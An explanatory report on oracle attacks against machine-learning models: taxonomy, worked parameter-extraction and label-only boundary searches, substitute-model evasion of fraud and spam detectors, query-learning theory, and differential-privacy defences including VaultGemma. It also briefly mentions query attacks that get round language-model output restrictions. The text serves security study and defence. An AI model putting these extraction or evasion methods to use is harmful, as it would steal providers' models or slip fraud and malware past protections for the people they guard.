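# Oracle attacks on AI systems: why they remain possible regardless of architecture

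## What an oracle attack is

An oracle attack is an attack on a machine-learning model in which the attacker only sends inputs and observes outputs, as any customer can. The attacker does not break into the server, tamper with the training data or copy the file that holds the model's parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model answers). Researchers have used oracle attacks to copy models, work out whether a particular record was in the training data, and find inputs that a model gets wrong.

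A query is one input sent to the model, together with the answer it returns. Queries cost money and take time, and a provider may cap them, so every attacker has a query budget, the number of queries they can make within these limits.

### NIST's definition and what became of it

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the United States agency for measurement and technical standards, defined oracle attacks in draft report 8269, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). The report divides attacks on a finished model into two groups. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier label it a speed limit sign. In an oracle attack, the attacker sends inputs through the model's programming interface and collects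 the outputs to infer something about the model or its training data.

The draft put three attacks under the second heading. Extraction recovers the model's parameters or structure. Inversion reconstructs data on which the developer trained the model, such as a person's face. Membership inference decides from the model's answers whether a given record was in the training data. (The draft's wording for this last attack is looser. It has the attacker test whether points "belong to the same distribution as the training dataset", which would count any typical patient as a hit, whether or not the hospital used that patient's file.)

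The draft's prose and glossary treat oracle attacks as separate from evasion, but its printed outline lists them under evasion. NIST withdrew the draft on 8 March 2023 and replaced it with a new taxonomy. The March 2025 edition of that taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the kind of damage the attacker wants to do, and its index of attacks has no entry for oracle attacks.

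| Attack | Tabassi and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Oracle attack | Privacy compromise |
| Inversion, or reconstruction of training data | Oracle attack | Privacy compromise |
| Membership inference | Oracle attack | Privacy compromise |
| Property inference (for example, what share of the training records has a sensitive attribute) | Not in the outline | Privacy compromise |
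| Evasion by queries | Evasion attack | Integrity violation |
| Energy-latency attack (inputs that make the model slow or costly to run) | Not in the outline | Availability breakdown |

In the newer taxonomy, the feature shared by the old group of attacks is a capability that Vassilev and colleagues call query access, meaning the attacker can submit queries and receive predictions. They assign it to extraction, membership inference, and black-box evasion, which is evasion by someone who cannot see inside the model.

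Someone who wants to copy a spam filter and someone who wants to get a message past it send the same sort of traffic to the same interface. Any change the provider makes to that interface, such as hiding scores or capping queries, affects both of them. This report therefore counts evasion by queries as an oracle attack. The term excludes evasion by an attacker who already holds the model's parameters. It also excludes energy-latency attacks, which need only queries but in which the attacker has little use for the content of the answers.

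### Where the word comes from

In theoretical computer science, an oracle is an imaginary box that answers one fixed kind of question without showing how it gets the answers. Cryptographers borrowed the word for real systems that behave this way by accident. The best-known case dates from 2002, when Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* described an attack on a common way of encrypting messages.

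The cipher works on blocks of fixed length, so the sender fills up the last block with padding in a set pattern. The receiver decrypts the message, checks the pattern, and sends back either an acknowledgement or an error. An attacker who has intercepted a message cannot read it, but they can change a byte, send the altered message to the receiver, and see which reply comes back. The reply reveals whether the altered message decrypted to valid padding. By trying different values for a byte until the padding is valid, the attacker can work out the original byte, then repeat the process for the next one, and so recover the text without learning the key.

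Vaudenay called the reply a side channel, a route other than the intended output by which information escapes, and he discussed ways to close it. A protocol designer can make the two replies look alike without losing anything users wanted, but a machine learning provider can't return the same answer to every input, because the answers are the product.

Designers of digital watermarks, the faint signals that mark an image or recording as somebody's property, faced the same problem at about the same time. Anyone with access to a detector that answers "marked" or "unmarked" can alter an image until the answer flips, then try small changes around that point to find out what the detector measures. Such a detector is already a simple classifier. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek applied the idea to machine learning in 2005, targeting spam filters. Their algorithm needed only the filter's verdicts.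 It chose its queries based on earlier answers, learning about the filter in order to find small changes that would get a message through.

Eleven years later, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied attacks on commercial cloud services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. These services let a customer upload data, have a model trained on it, and charge other people for each prediction. The business depends on keeping the model secret while strangers query it. The researchers showed that queries could reveal several kinds of model, using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for victims' models.

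### What the attacker can see

Researchers classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full access to the architecture, the parameters and often the training data, and can calculate which change to an input would move the output most. A black-box attacker can only query the system and must estimate that change from its answers. Grey-box cases fall in between, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, since the attacker uses only interfaces that exist for normal customers. They see white-box analysis mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case.

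Query interfaces differ in how much they reveal. The most limited ones return only a decision, such as whether an email is spam or whose face is in a photo, which is called label-only access. Many also return a score, such as the probability the model assigns to each class. In 2016, four of the five services that Tramèr and colleagues examined returned scores to high precision. An attacker can use even the ninth decimal place of a probability, which most customers don't need.

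A language model returns text, and some interfaces add the log-probability of each word. Vassilev and colleagues count both this extra output and the user's control over generation as part of how rich the access is. Users may be able to set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and a bias that makes particular words more or less likely. Some language models also write intermediate text before the final answer, and their providers choose whether to show this reasoning trace in full, in summary or not at all.

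Several of the services from 2016 also returned predictions for inputs with some features left blank. This helped customers with incomplete data, but it made some of the attacks far more successful.

### What the attacker may want

Recovering the parameters is an attacker's most ambitious goal. A lesser goal is a function that agrees with the target model on nearly every input. Tramèr and colleagues measured their success by this agreement, both on inputs that resemble the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole space of possible inputs, because a copy can match the target on the former and differ from it elsewhere. The term "model extraction" covers both goals.

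Often, though, a model's commercial value lies in how well it does some job. A copy that disagrees with the original on many individual inputs is a poor extraction, but it can still compete with the original if it does the job as well or better. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, aims to reproduce this ability to do the job.

Other attackers want information about the people in the training data. Membership inference can do harm by itself. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, showing that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to recover the content of the records.

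Some attackers only want a wrong answer, such as a scanner marking a malware file as safe. Vassilev and colleagues add a related attack on language models, in which the attacker uses queries to try to get around the developer's restrictions on the output.

Achieving one of these aims can help an attacker achieve another. An attacker who has extracted a fraud detector can study it at leisure to find fraudulent transactions it would miss. Tramèr and colleagues list this as a motive for extraction, along with not having to pay for predictions.

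### Three queries to a small classifier

A classifier with two input features, a and b, shows how an attacker can recover a model's parameters from its answers. Suppose it computes 3a − b − 1 and passes the result through the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The output is the probability that the input belongs to class 1. The attacker knows that the model has the form σ(w₁a + w₂b + c), but not the values of w₁, w₂ and c.

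Attackers can undo the logistic function. If the score is p, then ln(p/(1 − p)) is the function's input, so each query gives them a linear equation.

| Input (a, b) | Score returned | After inverting | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | c = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.881 | 2 | w₁ + c = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ + c = −2 |

Subtraction gives w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, and the attacker now has the whole model. Rounding the scores to three decimals barely changes the recovered parameters, which become 3.002, −1.002 and −1.000. A fourth query would test the assumption about the model's form. The recovered parameters predict a score of 0.731 at (1, 1), and a clearly different score would mean the attacker had assumed the wrong kind of model.

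With d features in place of two, the attacker needs d + 1 queries, provided the inputs are chosen so that no equation can be derived from the others. Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on logistic models they had trained on a range of data sets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. At Google's prices at the time, an attack would have cost under ten cents. The number of queries does not depend on the amount of training data, so a classifier with 100 features takes 101 queries whether its owner trained it on a thousand records or a hundred million.

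This is easy largely because the attacker is assumed to know the model's form. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, defines a family of such equation-solving attacks and notes that they require the attacker to know the target's architecture. Logistic models are also among the simplest classifiers, and neural networks are harder to steal.

Now suppose the provider removes the scores and returns only the label, class 1 when the probability is above one half and class 0 otherwise. The three queries above now return 0, 1 and 0, which fits infinitely many models. But the attacker can still search for the point where the label changes, which lies somewhere on the segment between (0, 0), with label 0, and (1, 0), with label 1. They query the midpoint, (0.5, 0), and get a 1, so the change lies in the left half. The next midpoint, (0.25, 0), returns a 0, so the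 change lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Each query halves the interval, and ten of them shrink it to 1/1024 of its original length, around the true value of a = 1/3.

That gives one point on the boundary between the classes. The boundary is a straight line, so a second point determines it. A search from (1, 0) to (1, 3), where the label is 0 again, converges on (1, 2), and the line through the two points is b = 3a − 1. The attacker has used 23 queries instead of three and can now predict the label of any input that isn't very close to the line.

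However many labels attackers collect, they can determine the parameters only up to a common positive factor. A model with parameters 6, −2 and −2 has the same boundary as one with 3, −1 and −1, so it returns the same label for every input, although its score at (0, 0) would be 0.119 instead of 0.269. An attacker who wants to resell the probabilities therefore has an incomplete copy, but one who wants to evade the classifier has enough, because evasion depends only on which side of the boundary an input falls.

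### Adaptive queries, substitutes and transfer

An attacker could write the three scored queries in advance and send them as one batch, but in the label-only search each midpoint depends on the previous answer. This makes the label-only search an adaptive attack. Adaptivity is usually how attackers get more information from a small number of queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern across the field, in which attackers use the answers to earlier queries to design more informative ones and so need fewer queries in total.

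Adaptive querying can extract a decision tree, even though the model has no equation to solve. A tree sorts an input through a series of tests ("is income above 30,000?") until it reaches a leaf, which carries a label and a confidence value. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the confidence value often differs from leaf to leaf, so it can identify which leaf an input reached. They changed one feature of an input at a time, watched for the point at which the confidence value changed, and worked out the tests one by one. Extracting two trees on the BigML service took 1,150 and 4,013 queries, and the copies matched the originals on every input tested.

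In the literature, "adaptive" can also describe an attack that has been redesigned to get past a known defence, and this report uses both senses. A defence that stops earlier attacks may fail against an attacker who has read how it works, so a test that leaves out such an attacker gives little evidence that the defence is secure.

Many attackers build a substitute for the target model instead of trying to solve for it. They send the target inputs, record its answers, and train their own model on the pairs. They then have full access to the substitute and can query it without limit, without charge and without the provider seeing anything. Tramèr and colleagues measured the advantage on a face-recognition model that covered 40 people. An earlier black-box attack needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face, or some 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries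 to build a substitute and then ran the reconstruction on that, with results that looked the same as those from the real model.

A substitute is useful for evasion because an input that fools one model tends to fool another, a property called transferability. The attacker uses the substitute to find a small change that causes a mistake, then sends the altered input to the target. Tabassi and colleagues also credit transferability with making the substitute resemble the target, but that resemblance comes from training on the target's answers. Transferability can occur without such training. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers on attacks that use a group of substitutes trained without querying the target. In that case the provider has no suspicious traffic to notice before the altered input arrives.

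Researchers only partly understand why mistakes transfer between models. According to Vassilev and colleagues, several studies found that different models learn decision boundaries that intersect, and another traced successful transfer to how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is. Transfer happens often enough for attackers to use it, so keeping a model's parameters secret protects it less than it seems to.

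Researchers disagree about whether any design can prevent these attacks. Some say none can, because every useful answer reveals information about the model that produced it, and an attacker can keep collecting answers. Others point to provable protections such as differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one training record changes the distribution of a computation's outputs only slightly. Still others think providers don't have to prevent attacks, as long as an attack costs more than it is worth.

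## The case that no design can prevent oracle attacks

The computer scientist David Rosenthal states this view on DSHR's Blog (2026). He writes that a language model, like many web services, responds to a query by revealing the relevant part of its internal data, so repeated queries could in principle replicate it. He expects little help from the law because, in his account, neither copyright nor patents cover these models, which leaves only trade secrecy. He thinks a customer who copies a model by querying it has probably broken the terms of service, but he considers those terms a weak protection.

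Government researchers make a broader and more cautious claim. When NIST announced an earlier edition of its taxonomy in January 2024, it warned that no foolproof method existed "as yet" for protecting AI from misdirection. Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote the taxonomy, said that securing AI algorithms raises theoretical problems nobody has solved, and that anyone who says otherwise is "selling snake oil". He was talking about attacks on AI systems in general, including the corruption of training data, not queries in particular. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues list three defences against extraction (limiting queries, detecting suspicious ones, and building architectures that resist side channels) and warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around them.

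None of this is a proof. Rosenthal's version also has a gap, because an answer isn't part of the model. It is only computed from parameters that stay on the server. A stronger version rests on three claims: systems that give the same answers are equally exposed to queries, whatever is inside them; hiding the internals doesn't change the answers; and anyone who can get answers can use them as labels to train a new model.

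### Same answers, same exposure

Suppose a bank runs its fraud detector as a neural network on one server and as a table of stored answers on another. If both return the same answer for every transaction, an attacker who can only send transactions cannot tell which one is replying.

Real systems are more complicated than a table because an answer may be partly random and may depend on what the same person asked before, as in a conversation or when a provider blocks a suspicious customer. Let the history h be the list of queries so far, with their answers. A system is then a rule that gives, for each history h and new input x, the probability S(y | h, x) of returning the answer y. Refusals and error messages count as answers. An attacker is a rule that gives the probability A(x | h) of sending x next after seeing h.

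Now take two systems, S and S′, with S(y | h, x) = S′(y | h, x) for every h, x and y. The claim is that any given attacker has the same chance of seeing any particular history whichever system is replying. The proof is by induction on the number of queries. Before the first query the history is empty in both cases. Suppose the claim holds for histories of t queries, and write P(h) for the probability of such a history. Against S, the probability that the attacker sees h, then sends x and receives y, is

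P(h) × A(x | h) × S(y | h, x).

Against S′, the last factor becomes S′(y | h, x). P(h) is the same in both cases by assumption, A(x | h) is the same because the attacker follows the same rule after the same history, and the last factors are equal because the systems answer alike. The claim therefore holds for t + 1 queries too. The attacker works out their final output from the history, whether it is a copy of the model, a guess about a patient's record or a disguised fraud, so its probability is also the same in both cases.

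The proof holds however much computing power the attacker has, and it covers adaptive attacks, in which each query can depend on the whole history. It also extends to systems that differ slightly. If the probabilities they give to any set of answers never differ by more than ε, each query adds at most ε to the gap between the two distributions of histories, so the gap after q queries is at most qε. For example, when ε is one in a million, a thousand queries change the chance of any given outcome by at most 0.1 percentage points.

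An architecture can therefore affect an oracle attack only by changing something that reaches the attacker. It may compute a different function, such as one that ignores small changes to an image, or return less with each answer. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) found that removing reasoning traces made a model's ability in mathematics harder to copy but made no difference for programming. The provider may also restrict who can ask and how often, or look for customers who behave like attackers. Karchmer (2022) studied a wide range of defences that try to detect extraction from the statistical distribution of a client's queries. The proof also covers these measures, because it allows a system's reply to depend on the history of the interaction.

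The remaining possibility is a side channel, such as response time. An attacker who measures response times can tell apart two models that give identical answers at different speeds, so the proof covers that attacker only if response time counts as part of the answer. If two models match in everything the attacker can observe, differences in the number of layers, the type of network or the programming language don't affect the attack.

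The same reasoning limits what attackers can achieve. If two models give the same answers but have different parameters, an attacker who sees only the answers cannot tell which model is in use. If the provider chose between them by tossing a coin, the attacker would guess the parameters correctly at most half the time. Swapping two hidden units in a neural network, along with their connections, produces such a pair because it changes the list of parameters but none of the answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that exact extraction is impossible, but that an attacker can instead rebuild a different model that performs similarly. The small logistic classifier in the previous section is an exception, because no other parameters produce the same scores. The claim of equal exposure therefore covers only goals that depend on the answers alone, such as copying the function or finding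 inputs that the model gets wrong.

### What hiding the internals achieves

Encryption protects the parameter file in storage and in transit. To answer a query, the provider must either decrypt the parameters or compute with them in encrypted form. Either way, the customer must end up with a readable answer, which an attacker posing as a customer can read too.

Secure hardware keeps a program's memory out of reach of the rest of the machine, so someone who breaks into the server, or owns the phone on which the model runs, can't simply copy the parameters. *PRADA* (2018), a paper on detecting extraction, observes that the prediction interface stays open even if the developer has secured the model against physical theft, whether the model runs in the cloud or on a customer's device. Vassilev and colleagues cite a side-channel attack that recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic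 signals given off by the device running them. Better shielding would hinder an attack like that, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from querying the model and learning from its answers.

Program obfuscation, a more ambitious approach, rewrites a program so that anyone can run it but nobody can understand how it works. With a perfect obfuscator, a developer could let people download a model without revealing its contents. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) defines perfection exactly. The obfuscated program must be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything someone can efficiently compute from it, they could also efficiently compute by querying the original program.

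Write C for the original program and O(C) for the obfuscated one. For every efficient adversary A who holds O(C), there must be an efficient simulator S who knows only the size of C and can query it, such that

|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1]| ≤ α(|C|).

An output of 1 means "yes" to some question about the program, and S^C is S with the ability to query C. α shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the program's size, |C|, grows, so holding the program must give almost no advantage over querying it.

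Under this definition, obfuscation can at best limit an attacker to query access, because anyone who holds a working program can run it on inputs of their choice. A provider who keeps a model on a server and answers queries already provides that level of protection, side channels aside.

For some functions, that level offers no protection. Barak and colleagues call a class of functions "trivially obfuscatable" if an algorithm can learn every function in it exactly from queries. The obfuscator queries the program, learns the function and publishes whatever the learning algorithm produced. This meets even the strictest definition of obfuscation, since anyone with query access could have made the same file. The logistic classifier with parameters 3, −1 and −1 is an example, because three queries that return scores reveal all of it. Its owner could publish the parameters and the program would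 still count as perfectly obfuscated.

The paper's main theorem is that no obfuscator can meet the definition for every program. The proof starts with two programs. The first stores two long random strings, a key and a reply, and outputs the reply when given the key and a row of zeros otherwise. The second, a tester, takes a program as input, runs it on the key, and outputs 1 if the result is the reply. Someone who holds both programs, however scrambled, can feed the first to the tester and get a 1. If they could only query the programs, they would have to guess the key, so they couldn't tell the first program from one that always outputs zeros. Holding the programs therefore reveals something that queries don't, which the definition forbids. The rest of the proof combines the two programs into one.

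The theorem is a warning for developers who let customers have a copy of the program. It doesn't help an attacker who can only send queries, because the proof depends on functions that queries can't feasibly reveal, so it isn't evidence that oracle attacks always succeed.

### Learning the task again from the answers

An attacker who trains a substitute model is repeating what the developer did, with the target's answers in place of the correct labels.

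*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) analyzes how much a learner can achieve by asking questions. Angluin had in mind software that learns from a helpful human expert, but the mathematics is the same whether or not the teacher wants to teach. The learner is trying to identify an unknown set, such as the set of all fraudulent transactions. In a membership query, the learner presents one item and asks whether it belongs to the set, which is the same as querying a classifier with label-only access. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete description of the set and receives either "yes" or a counterexample, which is an item the description gets wrong.

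One of her algorithms shows how these work together. Suppose a bank's system flags a transaction if it combines a new account with a large sum, or a foreign card with a night-time purchase. The system also records whether the payee is new, but this doesn't affect the flag. The attacker knows the five yes-or-no features but not the rule, and starts by proposing that the system never flags anything. The attacker gets back a counterexample: a flagged daytime transaction with a new account, a large sum, a foreign card and a new payee. The attacker then removes one feature at a time, leaving it out if the system still flags the transaction.

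| Features in the transaction sent | Answer | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Large sum, foreign card, new payee | Pass | The new account is necessary |
| New account, foreign card, new payee | Pass | The large sum is necessary |
| New account, large sum, new payee | Flag | The foreign card isn't |
| New account, large sum | Flag | The new payee isn't |

The attacker has isolated one of the two combinations with four membership queries. The attacker then proposes "new account and large sum" as the whole rule, receives a counterexample flagged because of the other combination, and reduces it in the same way. A final equivalence query returns "yes".

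This works for rules in which adding a feature can turn a pass into a flag but never the reverse. With m combinations and n features, Angluin's algorithm needs at most m × n membership queries and m + 1 equivalence queries. A rule with ten combinations drawn from 50 features would take at most 500 membership queries and 11 equivalence queries, although there are about 10¹⁵ possible transactions. Angluin proved that without counterexamples, when the replies to proposed rules are only "yes" or "no", the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of features.

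No commercial service answers equivalence queries, but Angluin showed that random examples can replace them. The attacker draws inputs at random, sends them to the target, and compares the labels with those of the proposed copy. Any disagreement is a counterexample. If the copy is wrong on more than a fraction ε of such inputs, the chance that it passes q comparisons is less than (1 − ε)^q. If ε is 1%, 459 comparisons bring that chance below 1%. An attacker who goes through several rounds of proposals needs somewhat more comparisons in each to keep the total risk small. The final copy is no longer guaranteed to be exact, but it is probably approximately correct, a standard the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

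The relearning argument requires, among other things, that the attacker have suitable inputs, because the guarantee covers only the kind of inputs on which the attacker tested the copy. Someone who tests a fraud detector with transactions made of random features may never come across the patterns that matter to a real bank. Angluin saw a related difficulty with medical images, where a learner asking about a particular kind of tumour would first have to produce a convincing X-ray of one. According to *PRADA*, researchers in 2018 were still designing extraction attacks for attackers without a large set of natural samples. A shortage of inputs is less of an obstacle with a language model, since anyone can write a question.

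The attacker's learner must also be able to represent the target function, or something close to it. It doesn't need the target's architecture, and a different one can make learning easier. Angluin discusses rules made of at most k combinations of features, where a feature's absence can count as well as its presence. For k greater than 1, a learner that uses only equivalence queries and must state every proposal in that form can't identify all such rules efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The learner can identify them efficiently if it may use a larger family of formulas that includes an equivalent of every such rule. A provider therefore gains little by keeping the type of model secret if attackers can use a more flexible type.

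Finally, the attacker needs enough queries, and the number of examples the developer trained on is a rough guide to how many. If a learning algorithm reached a certain accuracy with a million labelled examples, a similar algorithm should get close to the target with about a million of the target's labels on similar inputs. Attackers may need fewer, because they can choose the inputs and may receive scores as well as labels. But this estimate isn't proven, and for a model trained on very large amounts of data, it could be far more queries than an attacker could realistically make.

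Developers of large language models already treat relearning as a practical threat. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers distillation on collected responses. It also covers a method in which the attacker trains a third model, called a discriminator, to distinguish the copy's answers from the original's, then adjusts the copy until the discriminator can't. In effect, the attacker uses the condition from the equal-answers proof as a training target.

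### How far the argument goes

The argument is close to conclusive if "preventing" an attack means that a model's answers reveal nothing about it. Suppose an attacker has narrowed the target down to a set of candidate models. An answer reveals nothing about which candidate is the real one only if every candidate would have returned it with the same probability. If that holds for every input, the attacker can generate equally good answers from any candidate without sending a query. A constant function, such as a spam filter that lets every message through, meets this condition but is useless. If people pay for a model because they can't predict its answers from what they already know, those answers must reveal something about the model.

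Leakage is unavoidable only when a model's answers are useful because they depend on something secret. A company that runs a freely downloadable model for its customers sells something useful, since they save the cost of the hardware, but the answers reveal nothing about the parameters that customers couldn't look up. Providers of secret models can try to reduce leakage by returning less information, but *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), a paper on how developers can show that they trained a model, notes that this makes the model less useful.

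The argument is much weaker if prevention means keeping a particular secret from an attacker who can make only a realistic number of queries. The answers may reveal a lot about the function but very little about the secret, which is what differential privacy aims for with individual training records. Or they may reveal the secret too slowly for the attacker to recover it. For example, a password check that accepts one string of n bits rules out a string with every refusal, but Angluin proved that a learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries to be sure of the right one.

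Copying a model can be computationally hard even when its answers contain enough information to do it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that extracting a functionally equivalent model is NP-hard, which means that no method can efficiently copy every model through queries unless P = NP. The proof concerns the hardest cases, and the networks that companies deploy may be easier to copy.

The theory of attacks on language models' restrictions has a similar gap. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that, if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model vulnerable in principle. But the finding shows only that such a prompt exists, and an attacker still has to find it, which may take ten queries or more than anyone could send. Vassilev and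 colleagues argue that, despite these limits, testing a model against attacks before release is worthwhile because it can close off many routes and make a successful attack too hard for would-be attackers.

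## The case that some protections can be proved

A secret model's useful answers reveal something about it, but few providers need to hide everything. A hospital may not mind if a competitor copies its diagnostic model, as long as nobody can tell whose records were used to train it. The operator of a spam filter may worry only about the spam that gets through. Researchers therefore study each of the attacker's goals separately, and they have proved protections against some of them.

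### A ceiling on membership inference

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it that takes a data set and produces an output, such as the parameters of a trained model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

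When ε is small, the output is about as likely with or without the record. δ is a small allowance for cases where this does not hold.

A limit on membership inference follows in one step. Suppose D contains Anna's record and D′ doesn't. An attacker examines the output and declares her a member of the training set or not. Let S be the set of outputs that lead the attacker to say "member". Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the attack's true-positive rate, the chance of saying "member" when she is one, and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is its false-positive rate, the chance of saying so when she isn't. The definition becomes

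true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

The derivation assumes nothing about the attacker's method or computing power, and the attacker may even know every other record in the data set.

An attacker who wrongly identifies many people as members learns little about any of them, so the limit matters most when the false-positive rate is low. The table assumes a false-positive rate of 0.1% and δ = 0. The last column shows the largest share of the attacker's identifications that can be correct when half of the people tested are members.

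| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate | Highest share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.9% |

At ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. Applying the definition to the verdict "not a member" gives the 99.97% limit, which is hardly more useful.

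Organizations often choose values in this range or above it because smaller ones reduce accuracy too much. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 United States census, whose published figures had an ε of 19.61, which makes the factor e^ε about 330 million. They add that the mathematical analysis of private training is often loose, so the real leakage may be far below the proven upper bound.

An audit can put a lower bound on ε. The auditor plants easily recognizable records, called canaries, in the training data and then attacks the model to detect them. If the attack finds 5% of the canaries at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and δ is negligible, the differential privacy inequality implies that ε is at least ln(50), or about 3.9. A developer who had claimed an ε of 2 would have made a mistake. A failed attack proves much less, because a better one might succeed.

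### Private answers and private training

A provider can apply differential privacy to each answer or to training. To make the answers private, the provider can train many models on separate parts of the data, let them vote on each query, and add random noise to the vote counts. Anna's record affects only one model, so it can change at most one vote on each query, and the noise can hide that change.

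The guarantee weakens as the attacker asks more queries, because the privacy losses add up. As in the previous section, the probability of a history of queries and answers is a product with one factor for each answer. If Anna's record can change each factor by at most e^ε₀, then it can change the probability of a history of q answers by at most e^(qε₀). With ε₀ = 0.01, the total privacy loss is 1 after 100 answers and 8 after 800, when the bound is too loose to give meaningful protection.

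A tighter calculation, known as advanced composition, gives a total of about 1.6 after 800 answers if the provider accepts a δ of one in a million. But the total still grows, reaching 8 after about 15,000 answers. The provider must eventually stop answering, add more noise or give up the guarantee. Limiting each customer separately doesn't help if several can pool their answers.

Private training avoids this problem. The provider runs one private training procedure and answers every later query from the resulting parameters, without consulting the data again. Anything the attacker infers is then calculated from an output that is already private, and such a calculation can't increase ε. Researchers call this property post-processing. The ceiling is the same after a billion queries as after one, and it also holds for an attacker who obtains the parameter file. It no longer applies if the provider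 later trains the model on the same records without noise, or connects the model to a database that contains them.

### VaultGemma

VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google released for anyone to download, is the largest published test of private training on a language model. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe training it privately from the start on the same 13-trillion-token data set as an earlier Google model, Gemma 2. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Developers often add privacy only when they fine-tune a finished model on a smaller data set. That leaves the original training data unprotected, and the model may already have memorized parts of it.

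The training method limits how much any one piece of text can affect the model. For each sequence of 1,024 tokens, the program calculates a gradient, the change in the parameters that would help the model predict that sequence. It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, adds up the gradients in the batch, and adds random noise before updating the parameters. VaultGemma's training added noise to each parameter with a standard deviation of 0.61 times the limit. Across a billion parameters, the total noise is about 19,000 times as long as the largest contribution a single sequence could make. A pattern common to many sequences can still stand out from the noise if the batch is large enough, and VaultGemma's batches averaged 518,000 sequences. The privacy loss adds up over the 100,000 updates, as it would over answers, but it stops growing when training ends.

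The result was an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.74% of the training sequences. Sinha and colleagues also gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorization, even counting near matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorized a detectable amount.

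The guarantee protects a single sequence rather than a whole document or person. A long document may fill several sequences, and the sampling procedure could include a document up to seven times, with each repeated sequence counted separately. For text that appears in k sequences, the general theorem multiplies ε by k. Two copies raise the ceiling from 0.74% to 5.5%, three raise it to 40%, and four effectively remove it. These are worst cases, but someone whose address appears on dozens of web pages can't rely on VaultGemma's ε of 2. The developers also reused a tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) that they had built without differential privacy.

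The model lost much of its quality in exchange for privacy. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The first three rows come from Sinha and colleagues. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which scored the models' texts by the percentage of factual claims that a reference source supported.

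| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy of text on AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Factual accuracy of text on science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Private training may not explain all of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe.

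TriviaQA shows the largest loss of the five. This fits the method, because a fact that appears in only a few sequences resembles a private detail, and the noise hides both. Better methods may narrow the gap but perhaps not close it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that, on some constructed learning tasks, no model can be highly accurate without memorizing some of its training data.

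Differential privacy also doesn't prevent some kinds of attack. Vassilev and colleagues note that it offers no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model. They also cite several failed attempts to use it against property inference, in which the attacker tries to learn a fact about the whole data set. If 30% of a hospital's 10,000 patients have a certain condition, changing the share to 40% means changing 1,000 records. A guarantee designed for one record is far too weak to hide a difference that large, and a good medical model may need to learn the share anyway.

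### Certified answers

The mathematics of differential privacy also led to a guarantee against evasion attacks. Differential privacy compares two data sets that differ in one record. Lecuyer and colleagues instead compared two images that differ slightly in their pixels, and used inequalities from privacy research to show that noise could keep a classifier's answer the same for both. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter replaced Lecuyer and colleagues' bound with the best possible one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

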